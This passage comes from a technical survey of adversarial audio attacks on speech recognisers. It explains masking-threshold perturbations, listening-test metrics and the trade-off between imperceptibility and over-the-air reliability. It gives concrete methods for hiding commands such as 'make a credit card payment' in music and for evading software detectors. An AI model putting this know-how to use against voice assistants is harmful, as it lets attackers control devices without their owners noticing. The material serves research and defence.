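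Quiet and loud recordings received the same perturbation, so the loud ones also had higher SNRs. The conventional limit of 32 decibels evidently did not guarantee that people would miss the perturbation. This is partly because the limit compares the loudest moment of the perturbation with that of the whole clip. Outside the spoken word, where there was little sound to cover it, the perturbation's average level was often less than 20 decibels below the background.

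### How masking works

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies harder to hear, and can hide them completely. MP3 encoders discard parts of the music that other parts hide. An attacker can instead add the perturbation where an encoder would discard sound as inaudible.

Qin and colleagues calculate where those places are before they search for a perturbation. They cut the carrier into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second each, and measure the level at each frequency. They scale the levels so that the strongest frequency in each window is at 96 decibels. They then pick out the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that are loud enough to hear and stronger than anything else nearby. Distances between frequencies are measured on the Bark scale, which divides the main range of human hearing into 24 bands according to how the ear responds.

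Each masker raises the threshold of hearing most at its own frequency and less at frequencies further away. The effect fades quickly towards lower frequencies and more slowly towards higher ones, particularly if the masker is loud. The program adds the contributions of all the maskers to the threshold in quiet, which is the level a sound needs to be audible when nothing else is playing. The result is a masking threshold for every frequency in every window.

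For example, suppose that a window contains a single masker at 1,000 Hz with a level of 80 decibels. The perturbation has a level of 50 decibels at that frequency and at one Bark on either side. Qin and colleagues' formulas then give these values:

| Frequency | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with masker | Perturbation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 4 dB | 45 dB | 50 dB | 5 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3 dB | 72 dB | 50 dB | 0 dB |
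| 1,165 Hz | 3 dB | 59 dB | 50 dB | 0 dB |

Without the masker, all three parts of the perturbation would be easily audible. With it, only the part at 850 Hz should be, and only that part counts against the attacker. For one window, the penalty is

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta)=\frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples in the window, $k$ indexes the frequencies, $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level and $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold computed from the carrier. The penalty counts only the excess over the threshold, so making the perturbation quieter at a frequency where it is already below the threshold does not reduce the penalty. The attacker minimises this penalty, multiplied by a weight, plus the loss for failing to produce the target phrase.

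In the example, the attacker could raise the part at 1,000 Hz from 50 to 70 decibels, a hundredfold increase in power, without changing the penalty. The whole increase would count as noise in the SNR, so a masked attack can have a poor SNR and still be hard to hear. In the cello recording, the attacker could add a lot of hiss under a loud note but almost none during a rest, when the masking threshold falls to the threshold in quiet.

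Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, although noise-like maskers hide more, so their thresholds are conservative. The thresholds are still predictions, and playback can make them inaccurate. Qin and colleagues argue that a room filters the carrier and the perturbation alike, so thresholds calculated from the file should roughly hold at the microphone. But a masker and the sound it hides are often at slightly different frequencies, which a room can affect differently. If an echo cancelled a masker at 1,000 Hz but didn't weaken the perturbation at 850 Hz, the perturbation would become easier to hear.

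To test the thresholds on people, Qin and colleagues gave 80 online participants one of three tasks. The files in this test did not have to work when played aloud in a room. Each row of the table needs its own baseline, because people sometimes report noise in a clean recording or hear differences between two identical files.

| Task | Comparison | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
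| Report noise in a single clip | 19% for originals | 66% | 23% |
| Pick out the original from a pair | 50% by guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Call the two clips in a pair identical | 85% for two copies of the original | 24% | 76% |

People who heard one clip at a time did not find the masked attack significantly noisier than the originals, but they did better than chance at telling the two apart when they could compare them. Qin and colleagues call the examples "effectively imperceptible", which is reasonable for someone who hears the recording once but too strong for someone who has both files.

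The comparison figures also depend on what else listeners hear. In a later test that included much noisier clips, only 6% reported noise in the originals, down from 19% in the earlier test. Qin and colleagues think the obviously altered clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. Participants also got slightly better at spotting altered audio during the test, by about 3%. People going about their day have had no such practice and are not listening for an attack. *Hearing Without Noticing*, a 2026 paper on attacks hidden in music, designs the perturbation around what listeners pay attention to as well as its size.

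### What the automatic measures capture

Listening tests are slow, so most papers also report measures that a computer can calculate, such as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The SNR does not account for when the perturbation occurs, which frequencies it occupies or whether the original audio masks it. For example, concentrating all the energy of a faint hiss in a cello recording into a single click during a rest would leave the SNR unchanged.

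Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) reflects human hearing more closely. This International Telecommunication Union standard compares an altered recording with the original and predicts how listeners would rate its quality. Higher scores are better. It was designed for telephone speech, so it suits spoken carriers better than musical ones. *Adversarial Audio* (2019) uses PESQ to measure imperceptibility and reports an average of 3.6 for its own method and 2.4 for an earlier one. The newer method evidently distorts speech less, but a score of 3.6 does not show whether listeners would notice the alteration.

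Mel cepstral distortion compares the broad shape of two spectra over time. For each window, the program summarises each mel spectrum in a few numbers that describe the sound's timbre more than its fine detail. It then measures the distance between the two sets of numbers, usually in decibels, with lower values meaning a closer match. A faint hiss hardly changes the spectrum's overall shape while the cello plays loudly, but can change it completely during a rest. Unlike PESQ, the measure is not designed to predict a listener's opinion.

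For a single attack, the three measures tend to agree. When *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) loosened the limits on perturbations aimed at three kinds of audio software, the SNR and PESQ fell and mel cepstral distortion rose.

The measures are less reliable for comparing different kinds of perturbation. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), Liu, Sang and colleagues altered 10-second music clips in six ways and had 200 volunteers rate how similar they were to the originals. They then scored each automatic measure on how closely its ranking of the clips matched the volunteers' ranking, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The SNR scored 0.18. When volunteers chose which of two altered versions was more similar to the original, the SNR scored 0.26, PEMO-Q (a measure built on a model of hearing) scored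 0.31, and the best existing measure scored 0.44. Liu and colleagues trained a new measure that reached 0.65.

These low scores may exaggerate the problem. The alterations included changes of pitch and speed, which shift the whole waveform and sharply lower the SNR even when the music still sounds similar. None of the clips came from an attack on a speech recogniser. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), which studied attacks on speaker identification software, found that listeners' ratings rose steadily as noise-like perturbations became quieter. The SNR is probably useful for judging which of two similar hisses is easier to hear, but not for comparing a hiss with a click.

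In real attacks, too, SNR alone is a poor guide to what listeners notice. In Yakura and Sakuma's listening test, 12 of 25 people heard something abnormal in a clip with an SNR of 0.2 dB, where the perturbation was almost as powerful as the music, and 11 of 25 did in a clip with different music and an SNR of 13.4 dB. Vadillo told the University of the Basque Country that different types of audio would probably need different measures, and that finding a general one remains an open problem.

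### Equal error rate

The share of altered clips that listeners flag is a bad summary of a listening test on its own, because someone who flags every clip will catch every attack. The equal error rate accounts for both missed attacks and unaltered clips flagged by mistake.

Suppose that listeners rate 100 originals and 100 altered clips from 1, certainly clean, to 5, certainly altered. An evaluator can then treat different ratings as the cutoff for flagging a clip:

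| Ratings that count as a flag | Originals wrongly flagged | Altered clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 60% | 8% |
| 3 or higher | 45% | 18% |
| 4 or higher | 30% | 30% |
| 5 only | 10% | 65% |

The two error rates are equal when a rating of 4 or higher counts as a flag, so the equal error rate is 0.30. A higher rate is better for the attacker. It would be 0 if listeners detected every altered clip without false alarms, and 0.5 if they could only guess.

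Chen, Lu and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.33 for their attack, which disguises the perturbation as reverberation. At the cutoff where the two error rates are equal, listeners flagged a third of the clean clips as altered and missed a third of the altered ones. They did noticeably better than guessing, so the attack was hard to detect but still distinguishable from clean audio.

People may not use the balanced cutoff outside a test, since hardly anyone is suspicious of a third of the ordinary recordings they hear. A person who reacts only when certain, like the listeners in the last row of the table, would miss attacks at a rate far above the equal error rate. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a clip contains noise, gives only one row of such a table, which is not enough to determine the equal error rate.

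### Four versions of one attack

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, by Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, is one of the few studies to measure SNR, playback success and listeners' opinions for the same attacks. The researchers took 50 recordings of people reading English aloud and tried to make a speech recogniser transcribe each recording as each of four target phrases. The shortest phrase was "Please open the door". The other three were eight or nine words long and came from the same collection as the recordings.

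Ettenhofer and colleagues built four variants of the attack. The plain variant followed Carlini and Wagner and penalised the perturbation's energy. The robust variant kept this penalty and added robust optimisation, with added noise, random shifts in timing and eight newly simulated rooms at each step. The masked variant replaced the energy penalty with one based on masking thresholds, and the combined variant used both masking and robust optimisation. They also allowed for the stronger effect of noise-like maskers, whereas Qin and colleagues treated every masker as a tone.

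Twenty-five colleagues and friends of the researchers took the listening test as a survey in their web browsers. About two-thirds used headphones, and most were in quiet surroundings. The WERs below were measured against the target phrase in simulated rooms, and a quality rank of 1 is best.

| Variant | Search succeeded | Mean SNR | Simulated WER | Called clean | Called identical to original | Mean quality rank |
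|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.5% | 22.7 dB | 100% | 14% | 0% | 2.58 |
| Robust | 71.5% | 15.6 dB | 36.5% | 2% | Not tested | 3.68 |
| Masked | 95.5% | 7.1 dB | 100% | 36% | 44% | 1.18 |
| Combined | 76.5% | 3.6 dB | 26.4% | 6% | 0% | 2.56 |
| Original | – | – | – | 82% | 90% | – |

Based on the mean SNRs, the masked perturbations had about 37 times as much power relative to the speech as the plain ones. But listeners called the masked audio clean more than twice as often and ranked it much higher for quality. The combined variant had an even lower SNR but ranked about the same as the plain one. SNR alone was therefore a poor predictor of how listeners ranked the attacks.

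The masked variant sounded the quietest, but it was not imperceptible by the stricter standards. Listeners called only 36% of its clips clean, compared with 82% of the originals, and could often hear a difference when they had both versions. They correctly picked the original from a pair 80% of the time, close to the 78% expected if 44% of answers were guesses between clips that sounded identical and the rest were correct.

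For the plain variant, listeners also picked the original 80% of the time, even though none of them had called a plain clip identical to its original. Some apparently heard a difference but mistook the altered recording for the original. These percentages are rough because each comes from only about 50 answers, as the question about clean audio used two clips per variant.

All four variants did much better at hiding the target phrase. Everyone transcribed the original speech correctly. Only three people heard other words in the background, and one of them identified part of the target, the word "please" in a plain clip. But each person transcribed only one of the five versions, so only about five people tested each variant.

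Robust optimisation made the attacks much easier to notice. It reduced the share of clips that listeners called clean from 14% to 2% without masking, and from 36% to 6% with it. But the robust attacks often worked in simulated rooms, where the plain and masked variants never produced the target phrase. The variant that combined robust optimisation with masking had a WER of 2.9% for "Please open the door" and 55% for the most difficult phrase.

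In the results table, masking lowered the SNR by 12 to 16 decibels and reduced the simulated WER of the room-hardened attacks from 36.5% to 26.4%. According to the abstract, however, masking improved the SNR but raised the WER, whether or not the attack was also robust. The listening test supports the claim that masking made the attacks less noticeable, but the SNR does not.

In a real office, the attacks almost completely failed. The researchers played each file ten times through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and none of the four variants produced the exact target. Average word error rates ranged from 94.8% to just under 100%.

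The playback results contain a second inconsistency, probably because the column labels for the robust and masked variants are swapped. The labels assign the lowest WER, 94.8%, to the masked variant and the highest, 99.95%, to the robust one, and the caption also describes the robust variant as doing badly. But according to the text, the two variants trained on simulated rooms did slightly better than the others, with WERs of 94.8% and 97.4%. Two other tables also give 94.8% for the robust variant.

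Even the small differences between these WERs need careful interpretation. Ettenhofer and colleagues explain that the variants without robust optimisation scored below 100% only because some original sentences shared words with the target. The robust variant, by contrast, made the recogniser output individual words from the target phrase. This effect faded with distance, and the variant's WER rose to 97.6% at 2 metres and 99.0% at 3 metres.

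Simulating more rooms improved the attack in simulation but not in the office. In simulation, robust files for "Please open the door" produced the exact phrase 86% of the time if the search kept generating new rooms, but less than 20% of the time if it reused a set of 32. In the office, neither kind of file ever produced the exact phrase. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out something important, perhaps the way the loudspeaker and microphone alter the sound.

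Matching the simulation to the office helped more. The original search used reverberation times from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The researchers tried narrower ranges with the shortest phrase and kept the one that worked best in the office, 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. The WER fell to 74.8%, and 8.4% of plays gave the exact phrase. Two of the 50 files worked every time, which would account for almost half of the successes. In *Imperio*, by contrast, matching the rooms raised the WER.

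An attacker would find this hard to copy because the researchers chose the range by testing it in the room they were attacking. The listening test covered the four original variants, not these later files, so the study does not show how noticeable its only successful over-the-air attacks were.

### People and software that look more closely

Most of the listening tests above took place online, with participants using their own equipment. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that such tests cannot establish imperceptibility, because hearing and headphones vary too much. A proper test would need a soundproof room and controlled equipment. Even then, it could only show that its participants did not hear the attack, and someone with sharper hearing might still notice it.

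The paper also points out that software, as well as people, can check the audio. Software can inspect a recording before it reaches the recogniser, and it does not share the limits of human hearing. For example, it can measure faint energy at frequencies where speech normally has almost none, or amplify the pauses and look for a pattern. Such a program could easily detect the faint hiss in the cello recording, even though every customer in the café might miss it.

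The paper therefore proposes "surreptitious" adversarial examples, which have to pass software checks and sound plausible to a person. Plausible audio may contain noise that people can hear, as long as they accept it as ordinary. The paper's attack distorts the sound more than earlier ones did because it also has to pass the software checks. An online study with paid listeners tested whether the results still sounded plausible. The attack targeted speaker identification, but the same argument applies to speech recognition, where an attacker may also have to pass software checks.

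Masking thresholds can help the defender too. Dompteur, a defence described by Chen, Lu and colleagues, removes the parts of a recording that people should not be able to hear, then passes the rest to the recogniser. This also removes any perturbation that stays below the thresholds, so an attack that works against Dompteur has to use sounds that people can hear.

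## Why working over the air usually takes a stronger perturbation

Playing a recording through a loudspeaker tends to force attackers to use sounds that people can hear, as defences such as Dompteur do, even when the recogniser is undefended. The usual argument is that playback damages the perturbation in ways the attacker cannot predict exactly, so the perturbation must survive many kinds of damage. It therefore has to meet more conditions, which can never take less energy. Only this last step follows from logic alone. The others rest on experiments, which are also needed to show how much more energy the perturbation takes.

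### Playback damages the perturbation

Playback does much less harm to ordinary speech than to a perturbation. Qin and colleagues compared the two in 100 simulated rooms that they had not used to make their attacks. The recogniser transcribed unaltered speech with a word error rate of 15.42%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks and Qin and colleagues' own masked attacks never produced the target phrase, because neither method accounted for room acoustics. Attacks made with simulated rooms succeeded more than 60% of the time.

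Protopopov got a similar result with a real loudspeaker by leaving out one part of the simulation at a time. The full masked attack produced the target in 4 of 10 plays, with a phoneme error rate of 3%. Without simulated rooms it never succeeded, and the phoneme error rate was 91%. It succeeded twice without the device filter and once without the random timing. Each condition used only one recording, so the differences between 4, 2 and 1 could easily be due to chance. The rise in phoneme errors without simulated rooms is more convincing, because the rate also rose from 13% to 94% in the versions without masking.

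Perturbations are fragile partly because of how attackers search for them. Carlini and Wagner kept lowering the cap on the perturbation, so their final files barely work, and a small loss can make them fail. But a narrow margin doesn't fully explain the fragility. When Chen and colleagues tested an early version of their own attack on DeepSpeech, they found that the probability of a target character could fall from around 0.9 before playback to only 0.1 afterwards. They interpret this as overfitting, meaning the search had relied on details that were lost over the air.

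*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses perturbations to protect people's speech from automatic transcription, also treats attenuation, echoes and background noise as unavoidable in playback. Attenuation matters mainly because it brings the recording's volume closer to that of the noise.

### The attacker does not know the path in advance

An attacker usually cannot measure or predict the exact impulse response of an unfamiliar room, so the perturbation cannot rely on the frequencies that the room carries well.

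The attacker may also not know what equipment will be used. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid voice commands in songs. They played songs through their own loudspeaker, recorded the noise that the equipment added, and included that noise in the search for a perturbation. Because the attack might have worked only with those devices, they then replaced the recorded noise with random noise. This made the attack less dependent on particular equipment, but the perturbation had to work despite noise that no single device would produce.

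Yakura and Sakuma partly avoided the problem by using test plays in the room where they measured success to choose their final clips. Schönherr and colleagues object that this requires physical access to the room. An attacker without access would not know which version to pick, and would probably choose a stronger perturbation to reduce the risk of failure.

### Each further room is another condition

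An attacker who needs a perturbation to work in ten rooms has fewer to choose from than if five of those rooms were enough, because a perturbation that works in the five may fail in the others. If the quietest one for the five rooms does fail in any of the others, the attacker needs a louder one.

Research on images shows that attacks can need much larger changes when they must work under more conditions. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 flat images to withstand changes such as rotation, rescaling and noise. A classifier gave the intended label in 96.4% of trials, and the average change per pixel was 0.000056 on their scale. They also altered the surfaces of simulated three-dimensional objects, and these alterations had to work from many viewpoints and under different lighting. The change was about 100 times as large, but the success rate was only 83.4%. Changes to a flat image and to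 an object's surface are not strictly comparable, so the factor of 100 is a rough guide at best.

If the attacker cannot make the alteration larger, success may fall instead. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, studied patches, which are small pictures an attacker places in a scene to mislead an image classifier. In one experiment, they kept the patch size fixed and varied the range of angles each patch was made for. Patches made for a wide range did better on average than those made for a narrow range, but worse at their best angle.

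Audio experiments also suggest that working over the air takes a stronger perturbation. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, adding simulated rooms to the search under the same energy penalty lowered the mean SNR from 22.7 to 15.6 dB. Schönherr and colleagues' segmental SNR also fell when they simulated a much longer stretch of each room's echoes.

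*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports a related effect for software that removes noise from speech. The researchers kept the same limits on audibility but switched from a mix of simulated and recorded room responses to recorded ones only. The attacks still worked in these simulated playbacks, but their success depended more on the level of background noise. The paper suggests that the recorded rooms were more varied.

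### The least energy for a given success rate

Suppose that the carrier, the target phrase and the playback conditions are fixed. Let $s(\delta)$ be the share of cases in which the perturbation $\delta$ produces the target, where a case is one play in one room. The least energy that achieves a success rate of at least $p$ is

$$E(p)=\min\big\{\|\delta\|^2 : s(\delta)\ge p\big\}$$

Here $\|\delta\|^2$ is the sum of the perturbation's squared samples. A perturbation that works in at least 90% of cases also works in at least 50%. The quietest perturbation that meets the 90% standard is therefore one of the candidates for the 50% standard, and the quietest of those candidates cannot have more energy than it does. In general,

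$$p<q \quad\Rightarrow\quad E(p)\le E(q)$$

The highest possible SNR at each success rate is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\max}(p)=10\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|^2}{E(p)}$$

This is the trade-off curve. As $p$ rises, $E(p)$ cannot fall, so the best SNR cannot rise.

The proof uses no facts about sound, and it allows the curve to be flat. If playback didn't degrade the perturbation, one quiet perturbation would work in every room, and a 100% success rate would need no stronger a perturbation than a 10% rate. The curve slopes only because playback degrades perturbations differently from case to case.

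The proof also compares stricter and looser versions of a single requirement, so it does not show that an over-the-air attack needs more energy than a direct-input attack. A recording that works through a loudspeaker might not work as a file. A room could even help the attacker by boosting the perturbation's frequencies more than the carrier's. This advantage is unlikely to hold across many unfamiliar rooms, but only experiments can show how much more energy playback usually requires.

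The proof doesn't establish how steep the curve is. Going from 50% to 100% success might take 1% more energy or a hundred times more. The increase depends on how much the rooms differ, and probably also on the carrier and the phrase.

An attacker's algorithm may not find the quietest perturbation that works. The energy used in a successful attack is only an upper bound on $E(p)$, and a better search might succeed with much less. Schönherr and colleagues' search, for example, makes the target phrase more probable until the recording works in one simulated test room. It does not minimise energy, and its steps keep adding distortion. An attacker can therefore gain both reliability and SNR by replacing a poor algorithm with a better one, which may help explain contrary results such as Protopopov's finding that masking improved success.

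Energy alone does not determine what people hear, because masking can hide some of it. The same proof works for any fixed measure of audibility, such as the share of listeners who notice the perturbation, because the least noticeable perturbation that meets a 90% success target also meets a 50% target. But the least audible perturbation by one measure may not be the least audible by another.

### An example with three rooms

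A hypothetical recogniser outputs the target phrase whenever the perturbation arrives with an amplitude of at least 1. All the perturbation's energy is in one frequency band. One room passes the full amplitude in that band, a second passes half, and a third passes a quarter. The carrier is mostly at other frequencies and arrives unchanged in all three rooms.

An amplitude of 1 is enough for the first room, but the second requires 2 and the third requires 4. Each doubling of the amplitude multiplies the energy by four, so each further room requires a perturbation 6 dB stronger.

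The attacker can do better if there is another useful band. Suppose that in a second band the same rooms pass a quarter, a half and all of the amplitude, and that the recogniser responds if the perturbation reaches full strength in either band. An amplitude of 1 in both bands then covers the first and third rooms, for a total energy of 2. Doubling the amplitude in one band adds the middle room and brings the total to 5. If the SNR for a single room is 20 dB, the results are:

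| Rooms in which the attack works | Energy, one band | SNR, one band | Energy, two bands | SNR, two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 20 dB | 1 | 20 dB |
| 2 of 3 | 4 | 14 dB | 2 | 17 dB |
| 3 of 3 | 16 | 8 dB | 5 | 13 dB |

The attack needs extra energy to succeed in both versions, but the increase needed to cover all three rooms falls from 12 to 7 dB when the attacker uses the second band. An algorithm that only made the first band louder would end up 5 dB below the best possible SNR.

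The steps are also large because the rooms are so different. If the rooms passed 100%, 90% and 80% of the amplitude in a single band, covering all three would require a perturbation only 1.9 dB stronger.

### Turning up the volume

An attacker can make the perturbation louder without changing the SNR by turning up the loudspeaker. The microphone then receives

$$r = g\,(h*x + h*\delta) + n$$

where $g$ is the volume, $h$ is the room impulse response, $*$ is convolution and $n$ is the noise in the room. Doubling $g$ doubles the amplitude of both the carrier and the perturbation, so the ratio between them stays the same. The noise does not change, so the recording gains 6 dB on it.

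Playing the recording louder does not help against echoes or uneven frequency response, because the loudspeaker, room and microphone alter a loud recording in the same way as a quiet one. In the one-band example, the third room would still pass only a quarter of the perturbation's amplitude but all of the carrier's.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of volume with background noise of about 35 dB SPL. They tested two versions of their attack, one designed for reliability at 5 metres and one designed for better sound at 3 metres. At 65 and 75 dB, both versions nearly always produced the target phrase. At 55 dB, the reliable version succeeded about 90% of the time and the better-sounding one about 82%, and at 45 dB both did badly.

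They then fixed the volume at 75 dB and played music as background noise. The reliable version still worked well with the music at 50 dB. The better-sounding version worked well up to 40 dB, but its success rate fell to 85% at 45 dB and around 60% at 50 dB.

The kind of noise evidently mattered as well as its level. The better-sounding version did worse against music, even though it was 25 dB louder than the music and only 20 dB louder than the ordinary background noise. Music may interfere more with the perturbation because its pattern of frequencies keeps changing.

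Raising the playback volume has drawbacks that the SNR does not measure. A perturbation that is too faint to hear at low volume may become audible when the attacker turns up the loudspeaker, and loud playback attracts attention in any case. Above a certain volume, it can also overload the equipment.

### How much reliability cost in one experiment

Yakura and Sakuma's study reports the SNR at two levels of reliability, with the same carriers, phrases and room for both. The carriers were four-second clips, one from the Bach cello suite and one from "To the Sky", a pop song by Owl City. A small loudspeaker played them half a metre from a microphone in a meeting room. For the FM test, the researchers recorded the sound from a portable radio.

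The table compares the best SNR among versions that always worked with the best among versions that worked at least half the time, through both the loudspeaker and the radio. The last column shows the share of 25 listeners who heard something abnormal in the version that always worked.

| Carrier | Target phrase | Best SNR, always worked | Best SNR, worked at least half the time | Gap | Heard something abnormal |
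|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | hello world | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB | 2.6 dB | 36% |
| Bach | open the door | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB | 1.3 dB | 56% |
| Bach | ok google | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB | 4.0 dB | 48% |
| Owl City | hello world | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB | 0.4 dB | 32% |
| Owl City | open the door | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB | 1.2 dB | 44% |
| Owl City | ok google | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB | 6.1 dB | 48% |

The mean gap is 2.6 dB, so complete reliability required about 1.8 times as much perturbation power. The gaps range from 0.4 dB (about 10% more power) to 6.1 dB (about four times as much).

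The versions that worked at least half the time include all those that always worked, so their highest SNR had to be at least as high, even if reliability had nothing to do with the strength of the perturbation. The fact that every gap is positive is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. Only the size of the gap is informative, and even that is partly due to chance, because the highest SNR in a larger group tends to be higher.

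The versions chosen under the looser standard also exceeded it, with average success rates of 75% through the loudspeaker and 67% over the radio. The Owl City version of "open the door" failed only once in 20 plays. The gaps therefore mostly compare complete reliability with success rates of about 70%, not 50%.

The choice of carrier and phrase affected SNR more than reliability did. Among the versions that always worked, SNR was on average 4.3 dB higher for Owl City than for Bach, and it averaged 10.6 dB for "hello world" but only 1.4 dB for "ok google". Phrase length does not explain the gap between phrases, because "ok google" has the fewest letters of the three. An evaluator who compared a reliable attack using one carrier with an unreliable attack using another could easily mistake a difference between carriers for an effect of reliability.

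Both of the paper's tables show higher SNRs for the Owl City clip than for the Bach clip, though the text reverses this at one point. In the same passage, Yakura and Sakuma suggest that the singing in the Owl City clip already contains speech sounds that the attack can use, so the perturbation has less to add. This explanation fits the tables, but with only two clips, it is hard to rule out other causes, such as how much sound each clip has at the perturbation's frequencies.

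Yakura and Sakuma also tested which parts of their method (the frequency limit, the simulated noise and the recorded room responses) were necessary, with "hello world" as the target. Without the room responses, the search still found clips that worked, but their SNRs were −4.2 dB for Bach and −3.8 dB for Owl City. Adding the responses raised the SNRs to 9.3 and 11.8 dB. Every other combination of the three parts failed completely.

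The measured improvement is probably an underestimate, because the reduced method only had to produce a clip that worked through the loudspeaker, while the full method's clips worked every time through both the loudspeaker and the radio.

Simulating rooms made Yakura and Sakuma's attack quieter, but it lowered the SNR in *An Integrated Algorithm*. In *An Integrated Algorithm*, the attack without simulated rooms only had to work as a file, so adding rooms made the task harder. Yakura and Sakuma's clips had to work in a real room either way. The room responses made their search better suited to that task, so it no longer needed a very strong perturbation to overpower the echoes. In decibels, this improvement was at least five times the mean gap between the two levels of reliability, so the quality of the algorithm mattered more than the success rate it had to reach.

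The listening test covered only the versions that always worked, not the quieter ones from the looser group, so it doesn't show whether giving up 2.6 dB of SNR for complete reliability made the attack easier to notice. Among the clips tested, listeners tended to report something abnormal less often in those with higher SNRs, but with 25 listeners per clip the pattern is weak.

### The same commands with and without playback

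Yuan and colleagues provide a more direct comparison by attacking Kaldi both with audio files and over the air. The file test used 12 commands and 26 songs, and the over-the-air test included two of the same commands. For the over-the-air test, they played the songs through a portable loudspeaker, a laptop and a piece of broadcast equipment, and recorded them with an iPhone 1.5 metres away in a large meeting room.

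| Command | SNR, direct input | SNR, over the air | Words correct, direct input | Words correct, over the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a credit card payment | 15.8 dB | 1.7 dB | 100% | 72–90% |
| Call a phone number | 14.8 dB | 1.3 dB | 100% | 60–96% |

The SNR fell by about 14 dB for both commands, so the perturbation had more than 20 times as much power relative to the song. The attack was still less reliable over the air. "Success" here means the share of words that Kaldi transcribed correctly, so a rate of 90% does not mean that nine out of ten plays produced the whole command. The direct-input SNRs are averages over many songs, and differences between songs may explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

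Switching loudspeakers changed the share of correct words by up to 36 percentage points at the same SNR. The portable loudspeaker gave the best result for both commands, perhaps because it reproduced the sound more accurately.

Yuan and colleagues tested both attacks on people recruited online, 204 in all, and listeners noticed the over-the-air versions more often. The share who heard something abnormal ranged from 15% for soft music to 28% for rock in the direct-input versions, and averaged 65% in the over-the-air versions. Nobody identified any words of the hidden commands in either test. About 40% of listeners thought the noise in the over-the-air versions came from a loudspeaker or radio, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself. Yakura and Sakuma cite the 2.2% as the share who realised that the words had changed, but Yuan and colleagues reported that fewer than 1% thought they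 heard words other than the lyrics.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the amount of simulated noise in the search. As they increased it, the SNR of the resulting songs fell and the success rate rose, reaching 88% at 4 dB. The songs also sounded less like the originals and more like recordings of someone speaking the command. An attacker could adjust the simulated noise to balance reliability against the risk of being noticed. The results show only that an SNR of 4 dB was enough for 88% success with this algorithm, and a better search might have needed less perturbation.

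Yuan and colleagues conclude that sounds in the carrier song combine with the perturbation to form the command. When they used silence in place of a song, Kaldi still recognised the command, but the result also sounded very much like the command to a person. When they extracted the perturbation from an altered song and played it to the recogniser without the song, the attack failed. Yakura and Sakuma use the same idea to explain their results with Owl City.

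An attack that resists one kind of damage does not always resist another. When Yuan and colleagues tested a defence that added noise 15 dB below the level of the incoming audio, the direct-input attack almost always failed, but the over-the-air attack usually survived because its search had included random noise. When a second defence reduced the number of samples per second by 30%, which neither search had allowed for, the direct-input attack never worked and the over-the-air attack succeeded only 8% of the time.

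Yakura and Sakuma point out that all their Owl City clips had higher SNRs than Yuan and colleagues' over-the-air songs, whose SNRs were below 2 dB. This does not show that Yakura and Sakuma's method was better, because they used shorter phrases (two or three words, compared with ten or more) and placed the microphone a third as far from the loudspeaker.

The ranking reverses under a different measure, mel cepstral distortion, where a lower number means a closer match to the original. Chen and colleagues calculated it for clips that the two teams had released and got 25.1 for Yakura and Sakuma and 22.3 for Yuan and colleagues.

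### Separating the device from the room

These comparisons don't separate the damage caused by the equipment from the damage caused by the room. Chen and colleagues' tests of Carlini and Wagner's attacks help to do that. The attacks failed in the anechoic chamber at half a metre and in the office at 8 metres. Chen and colleagues also played them in the office at half a metre.

Moving from the chamber to the office at that distance made the transcripts only slightly worse. So at close range the device caused most of the degradation, and the room mattered more as distance increased. The two effects are not perfectly separated, because the office measurements still include distortion from the loudspeaker and the receiver.

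An attacker can allow for much of the device's distortion by using measurements from other equipment, because the four different receivers in the test had broadly similar frequency responses and a device's response does not change with distance. Measurements from other rooms predict echoes less accurately, especially at longer distances.

Chen and colleagues designed their attack around this difference. The initial version used 370 impulse responses from public collections, none recorded in the building where they ran their tests. It worked well at close range but not farther away, apparently because the search had adapted too closely to the rooms and devices in the collections.

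To correct this, they trained a second neural network to identify which of 21 environments a simulated recording came from. They then searched for a perturbation that still produced the target phrase but made the environment hard to identify. This discouraged perturbations that relied on features of any one room or device. They also penalised perturbations whose transcripts changed when they added a little noise. This produced the reliable version from the volume test.

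The better-sounding version also shapes the perturbation to resemble an ordinary sound such as music, and removes it wherever it is very weak so that more of the original recording stays untouched. The table shows how often the recogniser transcribed the whole target phrase correctly when there was a clear path between the loudspeaker and the microphone.

| Version | Up to 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 5 m | 8 m | Mel cepstral distortion |
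|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | About 100% | About 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.0 |
| Reliable | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25.2 |
| Better-sounding | About 100% | Over 90% | Over 90% | 50% | 5% | 21.1 |

Carlini and Wagner's direct-input attack had a distortion of 15.5. All three over-the-air versions changed the sound more, including the one Chen and colleagues designed to sound better.

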